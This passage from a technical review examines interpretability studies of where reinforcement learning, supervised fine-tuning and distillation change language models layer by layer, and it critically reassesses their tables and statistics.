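| Gate weights (relative change) | 0.0003 at layer 0 | 0.0018 at layer 45 |

The activations differed most where the experts, which hold most of the model's weights, had changed least. He and colleagues conclude that RL mainly taught the upper layers to route tokens differently. This is plausible, because a small change in a gate can send a token to a different expert. They did not test this by restoring the original gates, which would show whether the new behaviour depends on the changed ones.

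The second round, which used harder questions and a simpler reward, added a bump in activation drift around layers 20 to 24 that the first round had not produced. So the depth of the changes can depend on the data and the reward, even within one RL project.

He and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the finished model at the points where it opens its reasoning, closes it and gives its answer. At all three, uncertainty in the next-token prediction fell sharply between layers 42 and 47. The prediction settled by about layer 45 for the token that opens the reasoning and at layer 47 for the other two. Across about 32,000 generated tokens, the median settling layer was 44.

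They take this as a sign that RL localized reasoning in the upper layers. But they report logit lens results only for the trained model, so there are no results from before RL to compare them with. Output decisions may form late in this model with or without RL.

### Swapping and freezing layers

Intervening on the weights avoids the accumulation problem. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied three public training recipes for vision-language models (OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual). Each recipe provides an SFT checkpoint and an RL checkpoint trained from it. They divided each model's 28 layers into thirds and built hybrids that took some thirds from the RL model and the rest from the SFT model, a form of model stitching.

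The table gives each hybrid's change in score from the SFT model, in percentage points. Each cell lists the changes for OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and Revisual, in that order. The image test counts a mathematics question only if the model answers it correctly both from the image and from a written description of the image.

| Thirds from the RL model | Mathematics with images | Mathematics in text |
|---|---|---|
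| Early | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |
| Early and middle | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Early and late | 0, +11, −5 | −5, +12, +7 |
| Middle and late | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| All three | +6, +8, +3 | 0, +2, +7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that RL's useful changes are in the middle and late layers. The middle-and-late hybrid was the only one that improved on both tests in all three recipes. But the early-and-middle hybrid did about as well on average, gaining 3.5 points compared with 3.3. The biggest gain came from the early third alone, which added 19 points in MMR1, while the complete RL model added only 2.

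Noise may explain much of this. Every score is a whole number, which would fit a test of 100 questions. If that is the test size, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. The most consistent pattern is that every combination that includes the middle third improved the image score in all three recipes.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues repeated the RL stage of OpenMMReasoner with one third of the layers frozen:

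| Model | Mathematics with images | Mathematics in text |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21 | 26 |
| RL, nothing frozen | 29 | 34 |
| RL, early third frozen | 31 | 36 |
| RL, middle third frozen | 29 | 38 |
| RL, late third frozen | 27 | 34 |

The same SFT checkpoint scored 55 and 78 in the swapping experiment, so the test settings must have differed. With the late third frozen, the model kept 6 of the 8 points gained on images and all 8 on text. These results don't support the paper's statement that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains from RL. Freezing the middle third lowered a separate measure of visual perception from 33 to 25 but did not reduce either mathematics score.

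The freezing experiment suggests that RL doesn't need to change the early layers, since the model with those frozen did at least as well as the normal one on both mathematics tests. It doesn't show that any other third is essential, because when one part of the network is frozen, training may produce a similar improvement by changing another. Measurements of the weights also point to the middle of the network, where Li and colleagues found the largest updates after SFT as well as after RL.

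### Steering vectors trained with RL

If RL can reach a similar result in several ways, one way to compare depths is to restrict it to a single small change. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every weight in a model and trained only one vector added to the residual stream after each layer, rewarding correct answers in a required format. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers in its residual stream, so RL could adjust only 43,008 numbers in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

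On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the vectors raised that model's score from 0.6% to 73.8%. Full RL, which could change every weight, reached 78.9%. The low starting score probably reflects the answer format more than the arithmetic. Both methods raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66.0% to 87.2%. The largest shortfall on GSM8K was in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the vectors reached 79.9% and full RL reached 86.5%. LoRA, which trains small matrices, closed most of that gap.

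Sinii and colleagues interpret this as evidence that RL amplifies skills the model already has. This interpretation depends on their stated assumption that a steering vector can strengthen existing features but can't create new ones.

They also interpreted the vectors with a version of the logit lens, which finds the tokens whose output directions are closest to each vector. In the Llama model, the layer-2 vector was closest to programming terms and proper names. The closest tokens included "correctness" and "confirmation" at layer 17, and "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. This looks like a progression from checking to connecting statements, but, as the paper acknowledges, the method doesn't account for what later layers do to the vector. For the layer-2 vector, those layers are nearly the whole network.

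Training all the vectors together makes it hard to say which layers matter. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, trained a vector at just one layer, then repeated this for every layer. The table gives mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with layers numbered from 0.

| What RL could change | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) |
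|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Vector at the best layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The best single vector closed almost 90% of the gap between the starting model and full RL in both cases. The last-layer vector closed about half of it in Qwen and a fifth in Llama. Depth otherwise mattered little in Qwen, where a vector at any layer from 0 to 22 gave a score between 35.1 and 40.1.

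Part of the improvement is just greater confidence. These scores come from sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities, which lowers an uncertain model's score. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the starting models score 24.8 and 21.5 (Llama). For Llama, this closes two-thirds of the gap without any training. Under greedy decoding, the last-layer vector barely changed Llama's score, at 21.6, while the layer-10 vector raised it to 26.6 and full RL to 28.4.

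A poor score at one layer can also have a technical cause. In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored only about 21. Sinii and colleagues traced the low scores to the normalization step at the start of layer 25, which limited the vectors' effect. A vector inserted just after that step worked about as well as one at layer 25.

### What the trained vectors do

A vector at the last layer shifts each token's score by a fixed amount, so the logit lens is much closer to a literal description of its effect than it is at layer 2. The token most aligned with the vector in Qwen was "To". In Llama, the most aligned tokens were variants of "Step" and "final", but the alignment was weaker. On 1,000 problems, the vector raised the probability of "To" or "Step" mainly at the first token of the answer.

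Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. This raised Qwen's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. Much of what RL changed at the last layer was therefore how the model begins its response. This fits with the drift that Du and colleagues measured near the output at the last prompt token, although they studied a different model.

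The second-to-last vector passes through one more layer. Sinii and colleagues used path patching to test whether that layer's attention block or its MLP produces the effect. They inserted the vector at different points inside the layer and compared the scores. Inserting it after the MLP, so that it skipped the layer, gave roughly the score of the last-layer vector. Inserting it between attention and the MLP kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, so the MLP produces much of the effect.

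They looked for the rest of the gain in individual attention heads. A head uses "queries" and "keys" to decide how much weight to give each earlier position, and it copies information from those positions as "values". In Qwen, adding the vector to the queries or keys of any one head made little difference. Adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the full effect. The algebra explains why that needs no change in attention. A head's weights a sum to 1, so if the vector adds a constant c to every value v, then

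sum of aⱼ(vⱼ + c) = sum of aⱼvⱼ + c

and the constant comes out the same wherever the head is attending. The head is just another path to the MLP. A vector trained directly at the point between attention and the MLP reached 38.8, slightly above the 36.9 of the original. In Llama, no single head accounted for the remaining gain.

In the Qwen examples, the second-to-last vector favoured "calculations" over "solution", and newlines or code comments over continuing a sentence. These tokens tend to keep the model working instead of finishing early.

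Middle-layer vectors give the largest gains but are harder to explain. Sinii and colleagues tested whether a middle-layer vector turns into a later layer's vector by the time it reaches that layer, by tracking the shift that each vector causes at later layers. The shift from the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one trained at layer 20. Although vectors at different depths acted differently at intermediate layers, by the end of the network the average shifts from all the vectors except the last were similar to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector had a different effect, and its similarity to those shifts was only about 0.21.

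The vectors also keep some of their effect after other kinds of post-training. Sinii and colleagues trained a full set on each base model and inserted each vector at the same layer of the instruction-tuned version. The transferred vectors gave 94% of the benefit of vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version itself in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 74% in Llama-3.1-8B and 55% in Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer from the instruction-tuned versions to the base models was weaker, at 28% to 38%. At least some of the directions that help with mathematics therefore remain usable at the same layers after instruction tuning.

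None of this shows where ordinary RL makes its changes. A trained vector at layer 16 is enough to produce most of the improvement, but RL that can update every weight may spread its changes across many layers.

### How many weights does RL change?

Published estimates of the share of parameters that RL changes differ widely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL updates only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after RL and found that about 98% of its parameters had changed.

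Numerical precision could produce a gap this large. Developers commonly store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. The RL run that Bai and colleagues describe used a learning rate of 0.000001. With Adam, the usual optimizer, one step moves a weight by roughly that much, so a weight at 0.02 would need about 60 steps in the same direction before it rounded to a different stored value. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which the same weight would change at the first step. One training run could therefore appear to change nearly all the weights or only a small share, depending on which copy a researcher compares. Ignoring changes below a threshold can also lower the measured share.

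The audio model offers a rough check on the low estimates. *Audio-DeepThinker* used bfloat16 for training, and in that format a weight that changes at all must change by at least 0.4% of its value. The model's expert weights changed by 0.06% to 0.11% overall. If the paper also compared checkpoints in bfloat16, at most about 8% of the expert weights can have changed, counting each weight in proportion to its squared size, which is compatible with the low estimates.

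Bai and colleagues don't give a precision or a threshold for their 98% figure, and their count of 1.44 billion changed parameters is only about 10% of a 14-billion-parameter model. They also report almost identical results for RL and for two SFT models, with 97.8% of parameters changed in each and total changes within 1.5% of one another. The SFT recipe used a learning rate 50 times higher for about the same number of steps, so it should have moved the weights much further than RL did. The comparison may have picked up a difference common to all three models, such as a mismatched base checkpoint.

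The low estimate is therefore more credible for models stored in bfloat16, though many of the "unchanged" weights may have moved by less than the format can record. Neither percentage shows which layers contain the changed weights. A small share of changed weights also doesn't imply a small effect, since 43,008 numbers can reproduce much of RL's improvement.

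## Where do supervised fine-tuning and distillation make theirs?

SFT and RL change a model's activations in similar ways. Activations before and after SFT differ only slightly through most of the network, and the difference is largest near the output. However, experiments that train only some of the layers suggest that the middle layers matter most for SFT.

### Late layers differ most after SFT

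Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 at four sizes. One of their measures was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs:

CKA = ⟨K_base, K_SFT⟩ / (‖K_base‖ · ‖K_SFT‖)

Each K is a table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs at one layer, after centering. A CKA of 1 means the two arrangements match, and rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change the CKA. In the largest OLMo 2, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 for most of the network and rose above 12 in the last five layers.

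Some of that jump occurs because activations in both the base and SFT models grow much larger in the last fifth of the network, so the same relative change produces a bigger distance there. Even the last layers remained very similar when measured with CKA, which corrects for scale.

Zhao and colleagues did their own fine-tuning on another dataset to measure weight changes. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the attention weights changed by about 0.05 in early layers and just over 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and fades as it travels back. A twofold difference is modest, and the measurement leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of the weights. Li and colleagues found the largest SFT updates in the middle layers of their vision-language models, so the pattern may not be general.

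Zhao and colleagues also predicted the next token directly from each layer's output, much like the logit lens. In the largest model, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, then climbed above 0.60 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, before falling to 0.52 at the last layer. They interpret the climb as the point where the model's adaptation to the task emerges. But, as with the audio model's logit lens results after RL, predictions may also become readable this late without fine-tuning. On the paper's other measures of each model's internal geometry, the base and SFT curves nearly coincide.

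It is also unclear whether SFT alone produced the OLMo differences. The paper describes its checkpoints as SFT versions, but its list of suitable models includes OLMo-2-Instruct, which went through DPO and RL after SFT.

### Changing the output format mostly affects late layers

The late layers might change most because SFT usually teaches a new form of output, such as the layout of a chat reply. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), a study of robot control, offers a test of this explanation. It compares two versions of OpenVLA, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Both versions contain the same 32-layer language model and were fine-tuned on the same simulated tabletop tasks. The original chooses each movement from 256 discrete options, as if choosing a word, while OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers.

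Grant and colleagues fed both versions the same images and calculated the cosine similarity between their average activations at each layer. The similarity was above 0.999 for layers 1 to 15, fell from 0.997 to 0.980 between layers 16 and 28, and was 0.917 to 0.938 at layer 31, the last. They also compared four OpenVLA-OFT models that shared an output format but had trained on different sets of tasks. The similarity between these models was 0.998 or higher at layer 16 and 0.973 to 0.992 at layer 31.

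So, as the explanation predicts, changing the output format altered the last layer more than changing the tasks did, and neither altered the middle much. But the two versions differ in more than format, because OpenVLA-OFT also lets every token attend to every other token and produces several movements at once. All the tasks involved moving objects on a table, and a bigger change of task might have reached further into the network. Averaging the activations also hides anything that varies from one image to the next.

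Du and colleagues also found that the late-layer features RL strengthened mostly responded to layout. If late changes mainly reflect the form of the output, SFT and RL should change the late layers in similar ways whenever they teach similar formats.

### SFT works best in the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues tried to find out which layers matter by swapping blocks of them between the base and SFT models. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first fifth of the base model's layers with their SFT versions lowered its MMLU score by 0.001, and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The paper describes this pattern as an inverted U that peaks at the middle layers.

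These differences are too small to support a conclusion. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.004. MMLU is also a poor choice here because it measures knowledge that SFT barely changes, and a swap can locate the source of a difference between two models only if they differ.

The paper's stronger evidence comes from dividing the network into fifths and training LoRA matrices in only some of them, while keeping the total number of trainable parameters about the same. The table shows accuracy after training on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

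| OLMo 2 model | LoRA in every layer | Best-performing selection | Relative depth of that selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 0.22 in the 13B model and 0.25 in the 32B model. Training only the last fifth of the 1B model gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for all layers. Training the middle layers also did the least damage to the model's other abilities. On a set of general instructions, the 13B model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 14.54 after training the middle layers, compared with 14.53 for the base model and 14.70 after training every layer.

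The improvement in the 7B model is too large to be noise, but the other two improvements are only 0.03, and the table compares the best of several selections with a single baseline. The 32B model also did worse than the 7B model, which is odd and suggests that the training or the scoring fell far short of what either model could do. The best-supported result is that training only one end of the network works poorly.

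This is consistent with the late layers changing most. A change in the middle layers can affect everything the later layers compute, including which earlier words they attend to, while a change near the output can do little more than adjust the scores of tokens the model was already considering. Ordinary SFT updates all the layers at once, and the differences accumulate in the late activations. The LoRA experiment therefore shows where SFT can most usefully put new behaviour, though ordinary SFT may put it elsewhere. Sinii and colleagues got a similar result when they restricted RL to one vector, with the best layers at relative depths of about 0.3 and 0.6.

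### What SFT changes at each depth

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for the features behind these differences. Chopra started with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, and trained a separate copy on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, while tool calling had only 50.

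Chopra then passed the activations from before and after training through SAEs with up to 262,144 features, made for the original model. The table shows cosine similarities between the original and trained models, first for raw activations and then for SAE feature strengths. The last two columns show how much of the change lies along a single direction.

| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 | Largest direction, layer 7 | Largest direction, layer 22 |
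|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 | 79% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 | 68% | 17% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 | 89% | 20% |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 | 75% | 18% |

The raw activations barely seem to change, while the features change a lot. This can happen because activations often share a large constant part. Suppose each activation has a constant part of length 5 and a varying part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the varying part is replaced with an unrelated one of the same length, the old and new activations still have a cosine similarity of 25/26, or about 0.96. The SAE subtracts a constant before it looks for features, so it picks up the change in the varying part. It also has cutoffs, so a tiny change can switch a feature on or off. Some of the drop in feature similarity may come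 from the SAE itself, which was never trained on the new activations.

To measure how concentrated the change was, Chopra subtracted the old activations from the new ones at every token and applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in the differences, then the next most, and so on. In every task, one direction accounted for most of the variation at layer 7, while the change at layer 22 was spread over many directions. SFT may make one broad adjustment early on, which later layers turn into many specific ones. But a few enormous activations in the sample could also make one direction dominate at layer 7, since language models often have them at the first token of a text.

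### Why unrelated features flip

Chopra nudged the original activations along each of these directions and recorded which features switched on or off. A GPT model then sorted these features into categories using short descriptions of what activates them. Many had no obvious connection to the training task. After training on GSM8K, half of the features that switched at layer 7 concerned unrelated trivia. At layer 22, features for computer code were the largest group after both GSM8K (25%) and MultiNLI (40%), though neither task involves code.

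Chopra concludes that SFT isn't surgical, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. The SAE has 262,144 features in a space of 1,152 dimensions, about 228 per dimension, so the feature directions have to overlap. Any sizeable change will therefore move the activations along many of them. Training penalizes movement along the irrelevant ones only if it makes the model's predictions worse.

The feature labels can also be misleading. A feature labeled "code" may actually respond to brackets or step-by-step layout, which mathematics solutions also contain. In the tool-calling model, the share of flipped features at layer 22 that looked like unrelated trivia fell from 42.5% with the smallest SAE to 12% with the largest, perhaps because small SAEs combine several meanings in one feature.

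The percentages are also based on very few features. Chopra examined only the ten most frequently flipped features for each direction that stood out, so the 40% for MultiNLI is four features. We also can't tell whether 50% is high without knowing how common trivia features are in the SAE as a whole.

### The exception for safety training

Chopra reports the opposite pattern for one task, in which training on WildJailbreak flipped 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. Chopra suggests that safety training may work earlier in the network than other kinds of SFT.

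The count of 30 against 10 is misleading because each direction contributes ten features, so the comparison is between three directions and one. A direction was supposed to qualify if the number of features it flipped was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for all directions. At most 31% of the directions in a set can be that far above the set's average, so three could qualify only if the set had at least ten. But Chopra kept only enough directions to cover 90% of the change, and in the safety model the first covered 89.3% at layer 7. The set could reach ten only if the next eight directions together covered less than 0.7%.

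A likelier explanation is the method's fallback rule, which takes the top five directions when none qualifies. If the set contained only three directions, none could be more than 1.41 standard deviations above the average, so the rule would have taken all three. The feature similarities in the table don't depend on this rule, and they show that the safety model, like the others, changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

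### Distilled models don't use more of their depth

Distilled reasoning models have learned to write long solutions and check their own work, so one might expect larger internal changes than after ordinary SFT. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested whether these models also do more computation per token. They used the idea of effective depth, the point after which layers mostly refine a prediction instead of building new information. They measured it in three ways:

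- The layer where the network switches from erasing to strengthening. Hu and colleagues took the cosine similarity between what each layer adds and what is already in the residual stream. A negative value means that the layer partly cancels existing content, and a positive value means that it reinforces it.
- The layer where the logit lens prediction gets close to the final one, meaning that the KL divergence between the two falls below half its maximum.
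- The layer where the top five tokens from the logit lens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%.

The table shows GSM8K results for four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. Each cell gives the base model's effective depth, then the distilled model's.

| Model size | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16, 16 | 22, 1 | 23, 23 |
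| 7B | 28 | 11, 16 | 23, 24 | 24, 25 |
| 14B | 48 | 30, 30 | 40, 39 | 45, 44 |
| 32B | 64 | 46, 42 | 57, 55 | 59, 58 |

Hu and colleagues report no significant difference between distilled and base models, and suggest that distilled models reason better because they produce more text, not because they process each token more deeply. The smallest distilled model's value of 1 is almost certainly an error, since the same model scored 20 and 24 on two other tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens. Most of the other differences are one or two layers, and their direction depends on the model's size.

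This is decent evidence that distillation doesn't shift the whole computation to later layers, but it is weak evidence about individual features. Suppose distillation moved a self-correction feature from layer 14 to layer 10 and a formatting feature from layer 10 to layer 14. A probe could detect both moves, but effective depth would probably stay the same, because it averages over everything that the layers write. Even if only one feature moved, the change would hardly register among thousands of dimensions. The two logit lens measures could also miss an early decision, because they track when the next word becomes readable, and a model may encode the decision to check its work long before it produces the word "Wait".

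Removing layers gives similar results overall. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version while they solved GSM8K problems. Removing early and middle layers hurt both models most, while removing deep layers hurt the distilled model slightly less than the original. These results can't show where reasoning happens, because removing an early layer disrupts everything after it.

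### Features specific to distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked at individual features. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and their bases, using a mixture of reasoning transcripts and ordinary text. To rank the features, they compared the lengths of each feature's two directions:

score = ‖d_distilled‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_distilled‖)

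A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, and a score near 1 means it is specific to the distilled model. Most features were close to 0.5. The highest-scoring features included some for self-reflection, which were often active around the word "wait", and some for verifying a calculation.

These features affect behaviour. When Baek and Tegmark added one feature's direction to a distilled model's activations, the model repeatedly checked its answer to "What is 5-1?" Adding another feature's direction made it solve a number sequence in a few confident lines.

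It is less certain whether distillation created the features. The crosscoders used the length penalty that Minder and colleagues later showed can make a feature the base model already had look new. Baek and Tegmark also removed features that scored above 0.5 and were active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". This made those words much less likely in the distilled model but hardly affected the base model. But these features have longer directions in the distilled model by definition, so removing them takes more out of that model. A better test would be to add the distilled model's directions to the base model and see whether it starts checking its work.

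The crosscoders also covered only one layer, halfway through each network, so they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that moved across the midpoint.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that covers every layer. It replaces each MLP in the reasoning model with the base model's MLP plus a small adapter T, made of sparse features, that learns the difference:

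new MLP output = MLP_base(h) + T(h)

Because each layer has its own adapter, researchers can see at which depth the MLPs changed. The attention blocks still come from the reasoning model, so the adapters don't capture changes in them. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that just 2.4% of the adapter features were necessary and sufficient for the model's hesitation words. They also cite evidence that distillation can repurpose directions the base model already has, and evidence that it can add new mechanisms.

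### The teacher's text shapes the update

Kim and colleagues' own experiments show how much the result of distillation depends on what the teacher writes. They made a series of teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers briefly:

teacher = (1 − λ) · reasoning model + λ · short-answer model

As λ rises, the teacher fairly abruptly stops writing long reflective monologues. Kim and colleagues used three such series to train three small students with LoRA, always with the same SFT loss and, within each series, the same mathematics problems. Each LoRA update had 16 directions per weight matrix, and students whose teachers wrote monologues shared 5 to 8 of them. The update directions shifted most where the teacher stopped writing monologues. Its solutions also shortened most there, so either change could have caused the shift.

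Removing the shared directions from the trained students cut hesitation words from 22.0 to 0.6 per 1,000 words, and the average response from 4,820 tokens to 1,075. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 13.9% to 24.7%, still below the 26.9% the students had scored before any training. In one of the three series, removing random directions of the same size from the update worked almost as well. Kim and colleagues removed the directions from every layer at once, so the result shows how the behaviour is spread across directions but not how it is spread across layers.

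*OPMD* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about depth from an unusual form of on-policy distillation. A learned bridge first feeds the teacher's internal activations into a frozen student, and the student is then trained to produce the resulting activations by itself. In a case study, Shi and colleagues copied only the intermediate-layer updates from a distilled student into the original model. The hybrid's preferences between ways of solving a problem moved closer to those of the fully distilled student, but it remained much less accurate than that student. Changing the middle layers may therefore be enough to change which approach a model favours, while carrying out that approach also requires changes in other layers. However, this method trains the student's internal activations directly, and ordinary distillation might distribute the changes differently across layers.

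## Do the methods still differ when they start from the same base model?

Most studies so far compare one post-trained model with its starting point, and they use different base models, data and measurements. A fairer test applies several methods to the same base model. Studies that come close to this find clear differences in how much SFT and RL change the model, and in how easily steering can reproduce their effects. The evidence that the methods act at different depths is much weaker.

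### New attention heads at different depths

The most direct evidence that the method affects depth comes from Park, Jeong and Kang (2025). In *Thinking Sparks!*, they looked for attention heads that a model starts to rely on after post-training. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 28 layers with 12 heads each. They trained it with SFT on OpenR1-Math-220k, a public set of worked solutions, and separately with GRPO on the same problems or on GSM8K. They also examined DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

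The circuit extracted from each model is a small set of connected components that accounts for most of a behaviour. On problems from AIME 2024, the original model's circuit contained 56 attention heads. The table shows how many heads appeared in the circuit only after training.

| Training | New heads | Where they mostly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 32 | Early and middle layers |
| SFT | 34 | Middle and late layers |
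| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 | Scattered across all depths |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 | Scattered across all depths |

The methods also differed in how their heads changed during training. About half of the SFT heads had appeared by step 100, and most of those stayed. The GRPO heads appeared and disappeared throughout training, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which RL tries out heads and drops those that don't help.

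### How edge attribution patching finds these heads

Activation patching could find a circuit by overwriting one connection at a time and rerunning the model. That would be slow, because a network of this size has about 65,000 connections between its heads and MLPs, even if each head counts as having a single input. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients:

1. Choose a "clean" and a "corrupted" prompt. Park and colleagues used two ways of starting an answer to the same problem. For a trained model, the clean version began in its own style ("Okay, so I have this problem") and the corrupted version in the original model's style ("To determine the"). For the original model they swapped the two.
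2. Run the model on both prompts and record how the output of each component u differs. Call this difference Δz.
3. Measure how far the model's next-token prediction is from its prediction on the clean prompt, using the KL divergence L. Calculate the gradient of L with respect to the input of each later component v.
4. Score every connection by multiplying the two:

score(u → v) = Δz · (average gradient of L at the input of v)

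5. Keep the 5,000 connections with the largest scores, discard those below a cutoff, and list the heads that still have a connection.

Step 4 averages the gradient over many points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. A single gradient at the clean input would be useless because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there, which makes the gradient zero too. For example, if the divergence were the square of the distance from the clean activation, and the corrupted activation were 2 away, the true effect would be 4. The size of the gradient would fall from 4 to 0 along the line, so its average would be 2, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 would give the correct answer of 4.

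A head therefore counts as "new" if at least one of its connections passed the cutoff in the trained model and none did in the original. It may have been active all along. Tiny weight changes could also make a head close to the cutoff appear and disappear, which might explain some of the turnover under GRPO.

### The depth pattern depends on more than the method

Distillation and SFT gave opposite results in this study, with the new heads early in one model and late in the other. Both models learned by SFT on text from R1, so something other than the training algorithm must have caused the difference. The amount and mix of text differed, and DeepSeek started from the Qwen2.5-Math base model, while Park and colleagues used its instruction-tuned version as their baseline.

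The paper's examples also don't illustrate the claim that the SFT heads are in later layers. The five SFT heads it names are at layers 0, 3, 5, 7 and 11, all in the first half of the network. Two of those five also appear among the examples for both GRPO runs. But five heads out of 34 may not be typical.

Park and colleagues repeated the SFT and GRPO experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The SFT heads spread across the early and middle layers. GRPO activated many heads after step 500, also in the early and middle layers, so the two methods no longer differed much in depth. Park and colleagues hypothesize that because Llama is weaker at mathematics, both methods had to build up more basic skills. Testing this would take more than two model families.

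Whether training appears to change early or late layers can also depend on the type of component examined. In a coarser analysis of Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, Park and colleagues found that attention gained importance in layer 0, while features in the residual stream gained importance in the middle and late layers.

Finally, the prompts in step 1 differ in how an answer begins, so the circuits may consist largely of heads that distinguish "Okay, so" from "To determine". That distinction affects style but perhaps not whether the model solves the problem.

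### Removing the new heads

To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues zeroed the outputs of five to ten of them in two distilled models. For comparison, they also zeroed heads found only in the original model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
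| New after distillation | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Original circuit only | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a difference of one problem. In the larger model, removing the new heads raised the score by four problems. AMC, an easier competition, has more problems, but the smaller model's AMC score fell more when the original circuit's heads were removed than when the new ones were.

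Setting a head to zero also removes its average output, which later layers may depend on. A less disruptive test replaces the head's output with its average over other inputs. In a pilot of this test on the smaller model, Park and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of either the new heads or the original ones lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, so by this test the new heads were no more important than the original ones.

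Removing SFT heads had a far larger effect, cutting one mathematics score from 56.0 to 0.1. However, the scores listed without ablation match those of the original model. If Park and colleagues ran the ablation on the original model, it already depended on the "new" heads before SFT.

The results of rescaling heads are also hard to interpret. Halving the activity of the GRPO heads in the original model raised the same mathematics score from 56.0 to 63.0, and increasing their activity by 30% raised it to 60.2. Both changes lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3. If these heads simply helped with mathematics, increasing and reducing their activity should have had opposite effects.

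### SFT and RL on the same problems

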